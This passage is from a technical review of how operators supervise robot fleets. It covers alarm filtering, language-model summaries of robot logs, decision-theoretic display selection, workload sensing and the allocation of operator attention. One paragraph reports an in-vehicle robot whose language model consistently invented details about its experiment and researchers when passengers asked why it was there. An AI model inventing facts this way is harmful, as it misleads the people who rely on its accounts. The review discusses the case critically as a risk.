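Operators can allow for such errors only if they know what the software does. O'Hara and colleagues caution that an alarm system combining several processing methods may be too complex to interpret when time is short.

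### Filtering

Filtering removes an item for good. This does no harm when the item is an exact copy of another, such as the hundredth report of an unchanged battery level. It does harm when software averages the gamma signal over each minute and throws away the individual readings. A brief spike could come from radiation or a loose cable, and its shape might be the only way to tell which.

Many engineers use "filtering" for any method that shortens the alarm list, so published reductions need careful reading. *Practical alarm filtering* describes a system from the Idaho National Engineering Laboratory that ranked alarms and reduced their number. It cut alarm messages in a chemical processing plant by 90 per cent, which would reduce 30 messages in ten minutes to three, a number any operator could handle. But this percentage measures only how much the software removed. To judge whether the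 removal was safe, an engineer would also need to know how many of the removed messages mattered and whether operators could still call them up.

### Data that never leaves the robot

A robot with a poor radio link has to choose which data to send. The operator cannot look up the unsent data at the control station and may not know it exists.

Mars rovers are an extreme case. *Automatic detection of dust devils and clouds on Mars* (Castano, Fukunaga and colleagues, 2008) describes software for NASA's rovers Spirit and Opportunity. Dust devils are brief and unpredictable, so most pictures of a Martian plain show nothing of interest. The software compares pictures from the same sequence to find anything that has moved, then selects the pictures worth sending. A rover can therefore watch for much longer than if it had to transmit every picture. However, scientists who receive only the selected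 pictures cannot tell how many dust devils the software missed. They would need a sample of the rejected pictures to estimate that. Underwater vehicles are also limited in how much they can send, because radio hardly travels through seawater and sound carries far less data.

A robot can sometimes send less data without losing any information the operator would have had. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* describes robots in DARPA's contest that transmitted only the changes to their maps. The control station can rebuild the whole map from these changes if they all arrive. According to Mitchell and colleagues, sending only the changes raised the share of artifact pictures that got through from 30 to 100 per cent.

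On-board selection can also let too much through. Mitchell and colleagues note that in some runs of the contest, the robots reported possible artifacts 13 times a minute, which overwhelmed the operator. That is more than four times the rate at which refinery professionals began to fall behind on their alarms.

Thick shielding walls block radio in nuclear buildings, so the four robots might store their full recordings and send only alerts and small pictures. The operator could ask for more while a robot was in range. If a robot got stuck behind a wall or radiation destroyed its electronics, the recording of what had happened would be stuck there too.

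### Summaries written by language models

A language model can summarize a long recording in a few sentences. To produce the summary, software drops frames, names objects and picks out events, and the text doesn't show where material was left out.

*REFLECT* (Liu, Bahety and Song, 2023) describes an early system of this kind, built to explain why a household robot had failed at a task. The system summarises the recording at three levels. At the lowest level, vision software turns each camera frame into a list of objects, their condition and their relative positions, while audio software labels the sounds. The list includes only objects involved in the task and objects spatially related to them. The middle level keeps the frames in which something changed, such as when a sound began or the robot finished a step, and gives each a caption. The top level keeps only the end of each step in the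 robot's plan.

The language model GPT-4 starts at the top and checks whether each step achieved its goal. When it finds one that failed, the program retrieves the captions up to that moment and prompts GPT-4 for the cause. In one example, the robot tried to put a pot on a stove burner 44 seconds into the task, but its gripper was empty. GPT-4 traced the failure to the 36th second, when the robot had dropped the pot on the way to the stove.

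Liu and colleagues tested this on 100 simulated failures. When the robot had carried out a step badly, human judges found 88 per cent of the explanations correct and informative, compared with 56 per cent in a version where GPT-4 received all the low-level data as text and wrote its own summary. When the plan itself was wrong, the figures were 84 and 58 per cent. The fixed structure evidently preserved more of the important information than GPT-4's own summary.

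The simulation made the task easier because it gave the system exact information about which objects were present. Performance fell slightly with a real robot arm, where the vision software made mistakes. Removing the sound made explanations of badly executed steps about 20 per cent less accurate, since it is often easier to hear a robot drop something than to see it.

REFLECT works after the event. RONAR, presented in *I Can Tell What I Am Doing* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2024), narrates a robot's work step by step. It picks out key moments using changes in the camera picture, movements of the robot's joints and the start of each new step in the plan. It then summarises the surroundings, the robot's body and the plan at each moment, and a language model turns the summaries into a narration. The user chooses the level of detail. Alert mode reports only what needs attention, info mode gives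 a short account without numbers or part names, and debug mode includes every detail.

RONAR's developers recorded a home robot doing four chores, during which it failed 76 times, and counted how many of those failures were captured in the frames RONAR selected.

| Selection method | Average frames kept | Failures captured |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 1,018 | 100% |
| All three signals, sensitive setting | 251 | 74% |
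| All three signals, middle setting | 87 | 66% |
| All three signals, least sensitive setting | 19 | 62% |
| New steps in the plan only | 12 | 57% |

Even when the software kept a quarter of the frames, it missed about a quarter of the failures. Going from 19 frames to 251 raised the share it captured by only 12 percentage points, perhaps because some failures involve little movement, such as when a robot fails to detect an object in front of it. The narration may still report a failure that falls between two selected frames if later frames show its consequences. REFLECT used GPT-4 and RONAR's tests used GPT-4o, both now old. A newer model would probably write a better account of the same frames, but it could not describe a moment that none of them shows.

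RONAR is also designed to avoid repetition. This suits someone who reads every narration, but it could mislead an operator who divides attention among four robots. If one robot's arm jammed ten minutes ago and RONAR reported it then, the latest narration may omit the jam even though the arm is still stuck.

Newer systems put more safeguards around the model. In *Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026), a language-model agent monitors messages from every part of a two-robot laboratory set-up. It briefly summarises any error or warning for the experimenter, who decides whether to take control. This is close to briefing a supervisor, on a small scale. Because the summaries could contain errors, the agent has no authority over the robot's behaviour, and the experimenter can read the raw logs beside each summary.

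*Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (2026) ties a language model's explanations to an ontology, a structured description of things and the relations between them. The grounding is meant to make the model put recorded facts into words without adding any of its own. The test robot inspected a tray of computer drives alongside a person and left uncertain cases to the person. The language model is small enough to run on a single graphics processor, which could eventually allow explanations while the robot works.

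One risk is that the machine will invent information. *Why Report Failed Interactions With Robots?!* (2025) describes an in-vehicle robot that used a language model to talk to passengers. When testers asked it why it was there, a question that a sensor log would be unlikely to answer, it consistently made up details about the experiment and the researchers.

One anecdote does not show how often summaries of robot logs contain invented details. Good figures are scarce, partly because the common ways of scoring summaries do not count false statements. The 24 people in RONAR's user study rated narrations for naturalness, informativeness, coherence and overall quality, and a fluent narration with invented details could score well on all four. *From Robot Execution Traces to Monitoring Graphs* (2026) converts each summary and a reference text into lists of numbers that represent their meaning,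 then measures how similar the lists are. This is a reasonable test of whether two texts cover the same subject, but it may miss a single wrong detail, because "the gripper held the cup" and "the gripper dropped the cup" differ by only one word. To count invented details, someone has to check each statement against the recording.

### Linking a sentence to its evidence

An operator can make the same check if the system records which data each sentence came from. REFLECT already has most of what this requires, since its captions have timestamps and the program can retrieve the lower levels of the summary.

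The software could label every frame and reading from the four robots with the robot, the sensor and the time. Each caption would keep the labels of the data it came from, and the language model would have to attach the relevant labels to every sentence it wrote. The display would turn these labels into links. If the model wrote in a summary that the third robot had stopped at 14:06 because of a jammed wheel, the operator could click on the sentence and see the video, motor current and wheel speed from that minute. If the data showed the wheel turning freely, the operator would know that the explanation was wrong.

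Software could do some of the checking by rejecting any sentence with a label that does not exist or a number that does not match the reading. Causes are harder to verify. The data may show that the wheel jammed and that the robot stopped, but not whether one caused the other.

Links also don't help the operator find omissions, because they lead only from what the summary includes. A timeline would help. It could have one strip for each robot, covering the whole recording, with marks at the moments the summary used. If the third robot's strip had no marks for twenty minutes, the operator would know which part of the recording to open.

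## How can a system decide what is worth showing?

Software that ranks, merges or hides sensor data needs a way to determine which data matter. One answer comes from decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty. A reading is worth showing if it would lead the operator to a better decision and the improvement justifies the time spent reading it. In *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making*, Horvitz and Barry (1995) expressed this rule in formulas for the engineers who monitored the Space Shuttle's engines.

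### Monitoring the Shuttle's engines

Flight engineers at NASA's Mission Control Center in Houston monitored two large engines, which put the Shuttle into orbit, and three groups of small thrusters, which steadied and steered it. Their main screen packed data on all five systems together. If a fault appeared while a large engine was firing, an engineer had to decide quickly whether to continue the burn, stop it, or redirect the fuel to other engines. Continuing could destroy the engine or the whole Shuttle, but stopping too early could force the crew to ditch in the ocean.

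The Vista project, which began in 1991, gave these engineers software that diagnosed faults from the Shuttle's sensor data. It used Bayesian networks, which link causes to effects with probabilities. The networks included sensor failures, because a strange pressure reading can come from a faulty gauge or a faulty tank. The developers also asked experts how each fault, action and delay would change the chance of losing the mission or the Shuttle. Vista-II entered service at Mission Control in 1993.

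### Three measures of what information is worth

All three measures compare the decision an operator would make with the current display to the one they would make if something were added to the display. The formulas below use simplified notation.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| F | All the evidence the computer has |
| E | The part of F already on the display |
| e | Extra evidence the display could reveal |
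| H | A possible state of the machine, such as "the joint is failing" |
| p(H given E) | The probability of that state, judged from E alone |
| u(A, H) | The utility of action A in state H, where higher is better and a cost is negative |
| a(E) | The action that looks best to someone who has seen only E |
| t(E) | The time it takes to read E |
| Σ | Add up over all the possible states |

The first step is to find the action an expert would choose from the display:

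a(E) = the action A with the highest Σ p(H given E) × u(A, H)

The second step is to value that action using everything the computer has:

V(E) = Σ p(H given F) × u(a(E), H)

The expected value of revealed information (EVRI) is the difference that the extra evidence makes:

EVRI = V(E + e) − V(E)

EVRI is zero if the extra evidence does not change the action, however alarming the evidence looks. EVRI can also be negative, because an accurate reading may mislead someone who sees it without the other readings.

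EVRI treats reading as free. The net expected value of revealed information (NEVRI) makes utility depend on the delay as well, so that u(A, H) becomes u(A, H, t):

NEVRI = Σ p(H given F) × u(a(E + e), H, t(E + e)) − Σ p(H given F) × u(a(E), H, t(E))

Here a(E) is the action that looks best once the operator has allowed for the delay.

Both measures assume that the operator reasons as well as the best expert. The expected value of displayed information (EVDI) replaces this ideal operator with a forecast of what a real one would do. It uses p(A given E), the probability that this operator takes action A after seeing E, and adds up over all the actions as well as all the states:

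EVDI = ΣΣ p(A given E + e) × p(H given F) × u(A, H, t(E + e)) − ΣΣ p(A given E) × p(H given F) × u(A, H, t(E))

### A joint that may be failing

Suppose that one of the four robots in the nuclear building has a joint that may be failing. The operator can let the robot continue or withdraw it, with these costs:

| Action | Joint failing | Joint healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 100 | 0 |
| Withdraw now | 20 | 20 |
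| Withdraw in five minutes | 100 | 20 |

The core display implies a 10 per cent chance of failure. The expected loss from continuing therefore seems to be 10, which is less than 20, so the operator continues. But all the evidence together implies a 60 per cent chance of failure, so the expected loss is really 60.

One vibration trace, which the operator can read at once, would raise their estimate to 50 per cent. Continuing would then seem to cost 50, so the operator would withdraw the robot at a cost of 20. The trace is worth 60 − 20 = 40. The operator's estimate would still be too low, but withdrawal is the better choice at any estimate above 20 per cent.

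The robot has forty such traces, which take five minutes to read. If the operator could absorb them all instantly, they would also be worth 40, because they would lead to the same withdrawal. But the delay adds a cost of 5, and by then withdrawing a failing robot costs 100. Withdrawal therefore costs 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20 = 68 on average, while continuing still costs 60. The best choice is to continue, at a total cost of 65. Showing everything is worth 60 − 65 = −5, so the operator would do better with the core display alone.

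EVDI matters if the operator is a trainee. If a trainee who sees the trace withdraws the robot 70 per cent of the time, the expected cost is 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 60 = 32, and the trace is worth only 28. If a label reading "abnormal vibration" raised that share to 90 per cent, the trace would be worth 36. A designer could use EVDI this way to compare presentations of the same data.

### How Vista changed the screen

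In principle, software could calculate the value of every possible combination of data and show the best one. But the four-robot display has 148 items, which gives more than 10^44 combinations, too many to evaluate. Vista instead chose between a few layouts that its designers had prepared.

Each engine system had its own panel in a fixed place. The panel expanded from a short summary to a detailed view when the diagnosis pointed to that system or when the phase of flight made it important. In one example, a fault in the left engine enlarged that engine's panel and brought up the relevant trends on the right of the screen. Engineers could also open any data by hand.

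When the probability of a fault passed a small threshold, Vista listed the possible faults from most to least likely, and each entry linked to the related trends. It could also rank faults by the expected loss from delay in reviewing them, so a 5 per cent chance of an explosion might rank below a 60 per cent chance of a broken sensor on the first list but above it on the second. Another list ranked possible actions by expected utility.

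Horvitz and Barry developed the three measures after these features. They first applied EVRI in a prototype of the next version, Vista-III, where it controlled colour. The software calculated how much worse the decision would be if each item on the screen were hidden, and highlighted the most valuable items. This is a cautious use of the measure because every item stays on the screen.

However, valuing items one at a time can fail when the same important information appears in more than one item. Suppose two vibration traces each reveal the failing joint. If one were removed, the operator would still see the other and withdraw the robot, so each trace has a value of zero and the software highlights neither. Valuing items in pairs or small groups would reduce the problem but take more computing.

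Horvitz and Barry report that experts and trainees were enthusiastic about Vista, but give no data on whether it improved their decisions. They also suggest using the same measures to choose what to send over a slow link. A robot with 40 vibration traces to send from behind a shielding wall could then start with the one that would change the operator's mind.

### What the method needs

The first requirement is a good model of faults. The Shuttle's engines had a known design, and the developers could question people who had worked on the engines for years. Developers have neither advantage with a new robot in an unfamiliar building, so any estimate of the chance that a vibrating joint will fail may be little more than a guess.

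The method also needs utilities, and its results can be sensitive to them. If the penalty for withdrawing the robot were 8 instead of 20, the operator would withdraw it based on the core display alone, so the trace would have no value. If the penalty were 55, the trace would also have no value, because an operator with an estimate of 50 per cent would still continue. Someone therefore has to decide how bad an unfinished survey is compared with a robot stranded in a contaminated room.

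Finally, the method needs a model of the operator. EVRI requires the least modeling, because it assumes the operator reasons like an expert, and NEVRI adds only reading times. For EVDI, people who trained flight engineers built models of what a trainee would believe. They found it easiest to start from the expert's network and remove distinctions a trainee would not know. The developers still had to guess how beliefs affect actions, since people do not always choose what their beliefs imply. Horvitz and Barry considered EVRI more suitable for live missions, where only experts made the decisions, and EVDI more promising for training.

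A more basic difficulty is that all three measures rate evidence according to the computer's own conclusion. Suppose the software wrongly diagnoses a failing joint when a loose cover is causing the vibration. It gives a high value to the trace that leads the operator to withdraw the robot, and a negative value to a picture of the loose cover, which would persuade the operator to continue. The display then favours evidence that supports the computer's mistake. Horvitz and Barry recognised that their models could be incomplete and wanted future software to estimate its own reliability. Until software can do that well, it is much safer to use the measures to highlight data than to hide it.

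### Rules, anomaly scores and learned rankings

Most systems use something simpler than Vista's calculations. The main alternatives differ in what they treat as important.

| Method | What moves an item up | What it needs | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | A condition the designer wrote down | Knowledge of likely situations | Has no rule for a new situation |
| Anomaly score | Distance from normal readings | Records of normal operation | Promotes harmless oddities |
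| Learned ranking | Similarity to items that mattered before | Many past examples | Misses rare failures |
| Expected value | A better decision | Fault model, utilities, operator model | Repeats the errors of its models |

*SafeSpect* (2025), which presents an augmented-reality display for pilots who inspect buildings with drones, gives an example of a fixed rule. If the drone loses its GPS position, the display could emphasise its location marker and heading and hide less urgent data, such as how much of the building it has covered. The pilot can learn such a rule and predict what the screen will do. The user study found that an adaptive display could reduce cognitive load, and *SafeSpect* recommends letting pilots customise its content and placement. However, the number of rules grows quickly, because a designer who writes one rule for lost GPS and another for a low battery also has to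 decide what happens when both occur at once.

An anomaly score measures how unusual a reading is, so it doesn't need a list of situations to look for. A simple version divides the reading's distance from its average by its standard deviation, a measure of how much it varies. Suppose a robot's motor current averages 2.0 amperes with a standard deviation of 0.1, and now reads 2.5. Its score is 5. A gamma reading that averages 0.4 microsieverts per hour with a standard deviation of 0.3, and now reads 1.0, scores only 2. A display that ranks readings by score would show the motor current first, although the extra current may just mean that the robot is climbing a ramp. The score can also miss a slow rise in radiation if the software keeps updating the average and standard deviation as the level rises.

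Learned rankings use past cases to predict what will need attention. *HELP* (2026) describes a system for supervising and training many robots, in which a predictive model or a person on site flags a robot that needs help. The remote operator then receives a notification and sees the robot's camera picture in a headset. The person on site still matters because, according to *HELP*, experienced staff know when a robot is about to fail. A model trained on past interventions would reproduce the habits of the people who made them. If operators had never reacted to a slow gamma rise, nothing in the model's training data would lead it to rank one highly.

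Elaborate rankings can also be slow to update. In *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025), software suggested the next action to people supervising several drones, but took a few seconds to update its list. Operators were generally pleased with the advice, and their NASA-TLX workload scores did not change significantly. This delay could matter a great deal during an engine burn, though it matters little for a drone that is already stuck.

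Combining methods makes sense for the four robots. Fixed rules can cover known dangers such as high radiation, and anomaly scores can flag unexpected events. The effort of calculating expected values is easiest to justify for a few recurring decisions with serious consequences, such as when to withdraw a robot.

### Estimating how busy the operator is

These methods usually treat the operator's capacity to take in information as constant. But a trace that takes ten seconds to read in a quiet period may take much longer during an alarm flood. A display could adjust for this if software could estimate workload while the operator works.

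Most workload estimators learn from recordings of people doing easy and hard tasks, using patterns in the eyes, heart, skin or voice to distinguish the two. Others use behaviour. *Real-time prediction of short-timescale fluctuations in cognitive workload* shows that software can learn to predict swings in the workload of operators supervising a simulated drone fleet from recent events and their latest actions. The control station already records most of the data this approach needs.

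*REVELIO* (Oppelt, Foltyn and colleagues, 2025), one of the largest tests, combined recordings of 83 people who did a memory test, drove a simulator or played one of two video games. Its score, AUROC, is the chance that software rates a randomly chosen hard period above a randomly chosen easy one, so guessing gives 0.5. Eye tracking scored 0.83, facial movements 0.74, and body signals such as heart activity, skin conductance and breathing 0.62. The best combination reached 0.87. However, the software sometimes failed completely on an activity that had been left out of its training data. Software trained on a driving simulator might therefore be useless in a robot control room.

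Differences between people cause a similar problem. *Why Nonlinear Models Matter* (2025) tested wearable sensors on people whose data was not used to train the software, and average accuracy on the workload recordings was only 50 per cent. In *Facial Movement Dynamics Reveal Workload During Complex Multitasking* (2026), software given only data on how well a new person was doing the task was right 51 per cent of the time. Adding facial movements raised the best result to 53 per cent.

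A classifier can also achieve high accuracy without being able to tell levels of workload apart. *Workload-Aware Systems and Interfaces for Cognitive Augmentation* (2020) estimated workload from the way people's eyes followed a moving target, and reported accuracies from 75 to 97 per cent for two levels of workload. The lowest accuracy came with a precision of 37.5 per cent and a recall of 50 per cent, the same scores a program would get by always giving the more common answer. The highest accuracy does reflect a real ability to distinguish the two levels. With several levels of workload, accuracy on new people fell to between 40 and 56 per cent, though training on a person's own data raised it to as high as 85 per cent. Calibrating the system for each operator therefore seems worthwhile.

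Even accurate software produces many false alarms when overload is rare. Suppose an operator is overloaded for five minutes of a 100-minute shift, and the software judges each minute correctly 85 per cent of the time. It would flag about four of the overloaded minutes and 14 of the normal ones, so more than three-quarters of the times the display adapted, the operator would not be overloaded.

Oppelt and colleagues also point out that their software learned to recognise how difficult the task was, because nobody can measure mental load directly. Its estimates may therefore not match an operator's actual load. A skilled operator, for example, might cope easily with work that the software classes as hard.

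### What happens when the machine adapts?

Few experiments have changed what people see or hear in response to a live estimate of their workload. Aygun, Fu and colleagues did so in *Online Human Workload Detection for Behavior Adaptation in Autonomous Robot Teammates* (2026), using pupil size. Pupils widen slightly with mental effort but respond much more to light. So that the software could learn how their pupils reacted to light, each participant first watched a headset screen change from black to white in 18 steps. The software then subtracted the effect of light and treated the remaining change in pupil size as a sign of effort. A five-minute practice task provided each person's threshold for high workload.

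On a simulated space station, pairs of participants had to mark rock formations on a map and help two robots repair damaged power tubes. Normally the robots reported only which wing contained a damaged tube. When either person's workload passed a threshold, a robot that found a damaged tube gave the tube's exact number, waited beside it and issued reminders. Across 13 pairs, this raised the average number of repaired tubes from 4.46 to 8.54 and cut the number that broke from 12.23 to 9.23. Performance on the map task did not change significantly.

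The robots were in their adaptive mode 80 per cent of the time, though, so the threshold was not very selective. Aygun and colleagues argue that robots always in this mode would have missed other damage while they waited, but the experiment did not test this. Much of the benefit may simply have come from telling people which tube needed repair. A designer could provide that information at all times without eye tracking.

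In *SAHRTA* (Heard, Fortune and Adams, 2020), eighteen people did cockpit-like tasks on screens spread around a room. Every five seconds, software used their heart rate, breathing, posture and speech to estimate their mental, physical, visual, auditory and speech workload separately. If a person's eyes were busy, the system could use a sound for an alert and grey out status icons. If the person was speaking or the room was noisy, it delayed the sound or used a visual signal instead. It could also take over tasks people were neglecting or let them change radio settings by voice.

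During the overload periods, the average performance score was 0.56 without adaptation and 0.72 when the system changed only how it communicated. Ratings taken during these periods showed lower workload with adaptation, but the NASA-TLX scores collected afterwards were almost identical. The voice control worked unrealistically well because the software assumed that people had said the right frequency. More adaptation did not always help. When the system changed communication and also took over tasks, people kept the fuel levels in range for 61 per cent of the overload period, compared with 68 per cent without any adaptation. Only eight people took part in the adaptive conditions, so this difference may be due to chance.

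A display can also respond to where the operator looks, without estimating workload. In an experiment reported in *Eyes on the Mission* (Jei, Demir and Sasangohar, 2026), 25 military students commanded a simulated mission in which three drones searched for missiles threatening a convoy. An eye tracker followed their gaze on the main map display. The display alerted the commander to an important change, such as the loss of a drone, only if the commander did not look at the relevant area within three seconds. It did so by adding a message, changing a colour or making a box blink.

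Participants performed significantly better with these cues, and 88 per cent said afterwards that they had not noticed them. This suggests the cues were not distracting, but makes it harder to explain how they helped. The comparison condition had no cues, so cueing every important change, without an eye tracker, might have worked just as well. The approach is still attractive because a mistake does little harm. If the tracker misses a glance, the operator gets an unnecessary cue and loses no data.

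There is less evidence for removing items in response to gaze. *The Midas Touch in Gaze vs. Hand Pointing* (2026) reports a headset pointing task in which the error rate was 18.2 per cent with a display that reduced clutter according to gaze and 19.1 per cent with a fixed display. *Physiological sensing for situational awareness* proposes, as an illustration, filtering information for drone operators when brain and heart signals suggest sustained overload, but it reports no test of this. Such filtering could also hide an unusual reading in an emergency, when operators are most likely to be overloaded and the reading may matter most.

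Some operators need help staying alert. *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon in Air Traffic Controllers* describes a system that uses brain activity and eye tracking to detect falling vigilance, then changes the level of automation. When an operator is supervising four robots that need little attention, a similar system might hand back a small task or prompt the operator to check one of the robots.

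### Learning what attracts an operator's eye

Displays could also adapt to lasting differences between operators. Attune, the tool that Zhou and colleagues presented at a conference in November 2026, is designed to find these differences before a robot fleet goes into service. The operator watches camera views from two robots while an eye tracker records every shift of gaze. The software then replays some of those shifts, and the operator explains why they left one view for the other. A language model groups the answers into patterns, such as leaving a robot once it has finished handling an object. The operator corrects these patterns to produce an "attention profile" for the people who design the robots' behaviour and the display.

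Twelve people with no experience of the system tried it with eight minutes of recorded video. For each activity, Zhou and colleagues took its share of the participants' gaze shifts between robots and divided that by its share of the time. A score above 1 means that the activity attracted more gaze shifts than its share of the time would predict. Delicate handling of objects scored above 1, while driving and standing idle scored below it. This matters for designers because a robot that has stopped may be stuck, and operators may overlook it. One participant said they got bored when a robot got stuck, and paid attention again only when it seemed to have found something new.

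The profiles may reveal less about individuals than the name suggests. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement about which actions attracted attention was only 0.24 across all 12 people, but between 0.54 and 0.70 among those who watched the same type of scene, so what the robots were doing clearly affected what people noticed. Each person also saw a different combination of videos and talked aloud while watching, so the experiment cannot separate personal habits from these influences. The explanations may also be unreliable, since one participant could not tell whether the replay had restored a memory or created a false one.

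Nobody has yet used an Attune profile to change a display or a robot's behaviour, so its effect on performance is unknown. The profile records what an operator looks at, which may differ from what the operator ought to look at. For example, an operator who tends to ignore idle robots needs a stronger signal when one stops, but a display that followed the operator's preferences would make the habit worse.

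### Unstable screens, wrong estimates and surveillance

A display that keeps changing forces the operator to search for things again. Horvitz and Barry listed how much this instability hinders operators as an open question, and Vista limited it by keeping each panel in place as it grew. Displays that adapt to workload also change the workload they measure. If a simpler screen lowers the operator's workload, the software may restore the full screen, which raises the workload again.

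Heard and colleagues reduced this back-and-forth by waiting for three overload estimates in a row before the system took over tasks. They also used separate thresholds for predicted performance. The system could take over below 0.70 but gave tasks back only above 0.85, so small changes between the two had no effect. Waiting for three estimates delays the system's response, because at five-second intervals they take at least ten seconds from first to last, and each one draws on the previous 30 seconds of data. An operator who receives an alert every 20 seconds could already be falling behind by then. Heard and colleagues conclude that designers need data from the real task to choose how quickly the system should respond.

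Wrong workload estimates matter more for some adaptations than for others. *Towards a Unified Modality-Agnostic Multimodal Framework for Cognitive Workload Assessment* (2026) warns that a misjudgement could trigger an inappropriate intervention or leave a struggling operator without help. At present accuracy, software could reasonably use an estimate to delay a routine battery report or add a cue, but it should not use one to hide a radiation reading.

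The sensors also create a record of the operator. Gaze data can show when the operator was inattentive, and heart data may reveal stress or illness. Zhou and colleagues warn that employers could reuse calibration data for workplace surveillance, especially if repeated sessions build a detailed profile. They recommend limits on access, storage and the sharing of raw gaze video, and deletion after the calibration session. *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (2021), a white paper on robots in hazardous environments, asks developers to show that monitoring does not become surveillance, and calls for transparency and informed consent.

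Software on the operator's own console could estimate workload and discard the raw recordings within seconds. That would remove much of the risk, though an employer could still use a stored history of "high" and "low" estimates against someone in a performance review. A worker may also consent to the sensors only because they fear the consequences of refusing their employer, so the display has to work well for an operator who declines them.

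## How is attention divided when one person supervises many machines?

With one robot, software only has to choose which data to show, but with a fleet it also has to choose which robot the operator should help first. A good choice of robot depends on how long each one can work without help and how long the operator takes to help it. These two times also limit how many robots one person can supervise.

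### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of machines one operator can supervise effectively, and it is usually estimated from neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps performing acceptably after the operator turns away. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to get the robot working properly again. Olsen and Goodrich proposed this method in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), and Crandall and colleagues developed it in *Validating Human-Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (2005).

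Suppose each robot runs well for 180 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention. While the first robot runs alone, the operator has time to help 180/30 = 6 others. Counting the first robot, the fan-out is seven:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

This assumes that the operator moves instantly from one robot to the next. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008), Cummings and Mitchell added the time robots spend waiting. A robot may wait because the operator is busy with another one, needs a moment to get their bearings, or has not noticed the problem. The formula becomes:

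fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

| Neglect time | Interaction time | Waiting time | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 s | 30 s | 0 s | 7 |
| 180 s | 20 s | 0 s | 10 |
| 180 s | 30 s | 30 s | 4 |
| 180 s | 20 s | 30 s | 4.6 |

If the operator never kept robots waiting, a display that shortened each interaction from 30 to 20 seconds would let the operator supervise three more robots. With 30 seconds of waiting, the same display raises the fan-out only from 4 to 4.6, less than one additional robot. Eliminating the waiting while leaving interactions at 30 seconds would bring the fan-out back to seven. A display that quickly directs the operator to the right robot can therefore help more than one that shortens interactions.

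In Cummings and Mitchell's drone simulation, waiting cut the predicted fan-out (the number of drones one operator can supervise) by up to 67 per cent, mostly because operators had lost track of the situation. Even when the drones needed help only in exceptional cases, this loss of awareness cut the predicted fan-out by 36 per cent.

The formula counts all waiting as if it used up the operator's time, which makes its estimate too low when the operator is helping a second robot while the first one waits. It also uses averages, which can make the estimate too high. A fan-out of seven works only if the robots take turns, each needing help just as the operator finishes with the previous one.

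If the robots in the first row of the table need help at random moments, a standard queueing model (one repairer, several machines, randomly varying times) gives an average wait of about 48 seconds with seven robots and 16 seconds with four. With seven, about two robots are out of action at any moment, even though the operator is idle for almost a fifth of the time. A calculated fan-out of exactly four would therefore leave too little margin for supervising the four robots in the nuclear building.

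### One commander and a hundred robots

Estimates of how many robots one person can supervise vary widely. *Should we get involved?* (Bolarinwa, Giuliani and Bremner, 2025) cites a simulation of surveillance robots in which the limit was three. Xu and colleagues concluded that their pilots could supervise five to ten drones before resorting to reacting to alerts.

The highest figure comes from OFFSET, a DARPA programme that tested robot swarms at US Army urban training sites. *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes missions in which one commander directed a mixed swarm of ground robots and drones. The commander gave orders to groups, such as to watch a building, and software decided which robots would go and how. One interaction could set many robots to work, whereas the fan-out formula assumes that the operator helps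 each robot separately.

The researchers estimated the commander's workload from five components, much as Heard and colleagues did in their adaptive system. The estimates often exceeded the overload threshold, but the commander still completed the missions. This is good evidence that a trained person can direct a hundred robots by giving orders to groups, but not that the same person could sort out a hundred separate problems. Because the field exercise had no controlled comparison, it also cannot show how much a smaller swarm would have reduced the overload.

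### Choosing the next robot

When several robots need help, the simplest rule is to help them in the order their requests arrive, but this ignores urgency. A robot stuck behind a closed door can wait ten minutes without harm, while one sliding towards a stairwell may be lost in that time.

One alternative is to learn the operator's priorities. *Scaled Autonomy* (Swamy and colleagues, 2020) starts with few enough robots that the operator can easily compare them and choose which one to steer. From these choices, software learns to score each robot's situation so that the robots the operator chose tend to score highest. With a larger fleet, the software scores every robot and gives the operator control of the one they would probably have chosen if they could watch them all.

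The scores also determine how confident the software is about which robot the operator would choose. The chance of choosing a particular robot is e^(its score) divided by the sum of e^(score) over all the robots. If four robots score 2, 1, 0 and 0, the chances are 61, 22, 8 and 8 per cent. This allows for operators who sometimes choose poorly. The method helped twelve people with a simulated navigation task, and the researchers also demonstrated it on real robots. But like other rankings learned from people's past choices, it copies their consistent mistakes, such as overlooking idle robots.

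Rosenfeld and colleagues (2017), in *Intelligent Agent Supporting Human–Multi-Robot Team Collaboration*, instead used software that estimates how much each possible action would help the mission in the short term and recommends the best one, such as freeing a stuck robot. The operator can ignore the advice. In search-and-rescue trials with 44 non-experts and ten inexpensive robots, the advice improved the team's performance and the operators' satisfaction. Looking only one step ahead keeps the calculation manageable, but the software can miss an action whose benefit comes later. The 2025 advising agent applies the same idea to drones.

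A third method treats choosing which robot to help as a bandit problem, in which a gambler can play only one slot machine at a time and must decide which to play next. In the "restless" version, the machines keep changing while nobody plays them, as robots do while nobody helps them. *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance* (Dahiya and colleagues, 2022) models robots that work through a series of tasks and may get stuck at any of them.

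Finding the best policy for a whole fleet soon becomes impossible as robots are added. If each robot can be in ten conditions, four robots have 10,000 combinations and twenty have 10^20. Dahiya and colleagues instead calculate an index for each condition of each robot, which measures how much the operator's help is worth in that condition. Twenty robots need only 200 values, and the operator always goes to the robot whose current condition has the highest index. The researchers worked out when this shortcut is valid and tested it in simulation. The method needs good estimates of how often robots fail, and it treats their failures as independent.

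### When should the operator step in?

A robot that could use help may still do better if the operator leaves it alone. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) examined this in 16 search missions with the team from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. The team tied for the top score in the final of DARPA's Subterranean Challenge. Four missions were earlier cave runs that the researchers analysed afterwards, and the other twelve were a controlled experiment.

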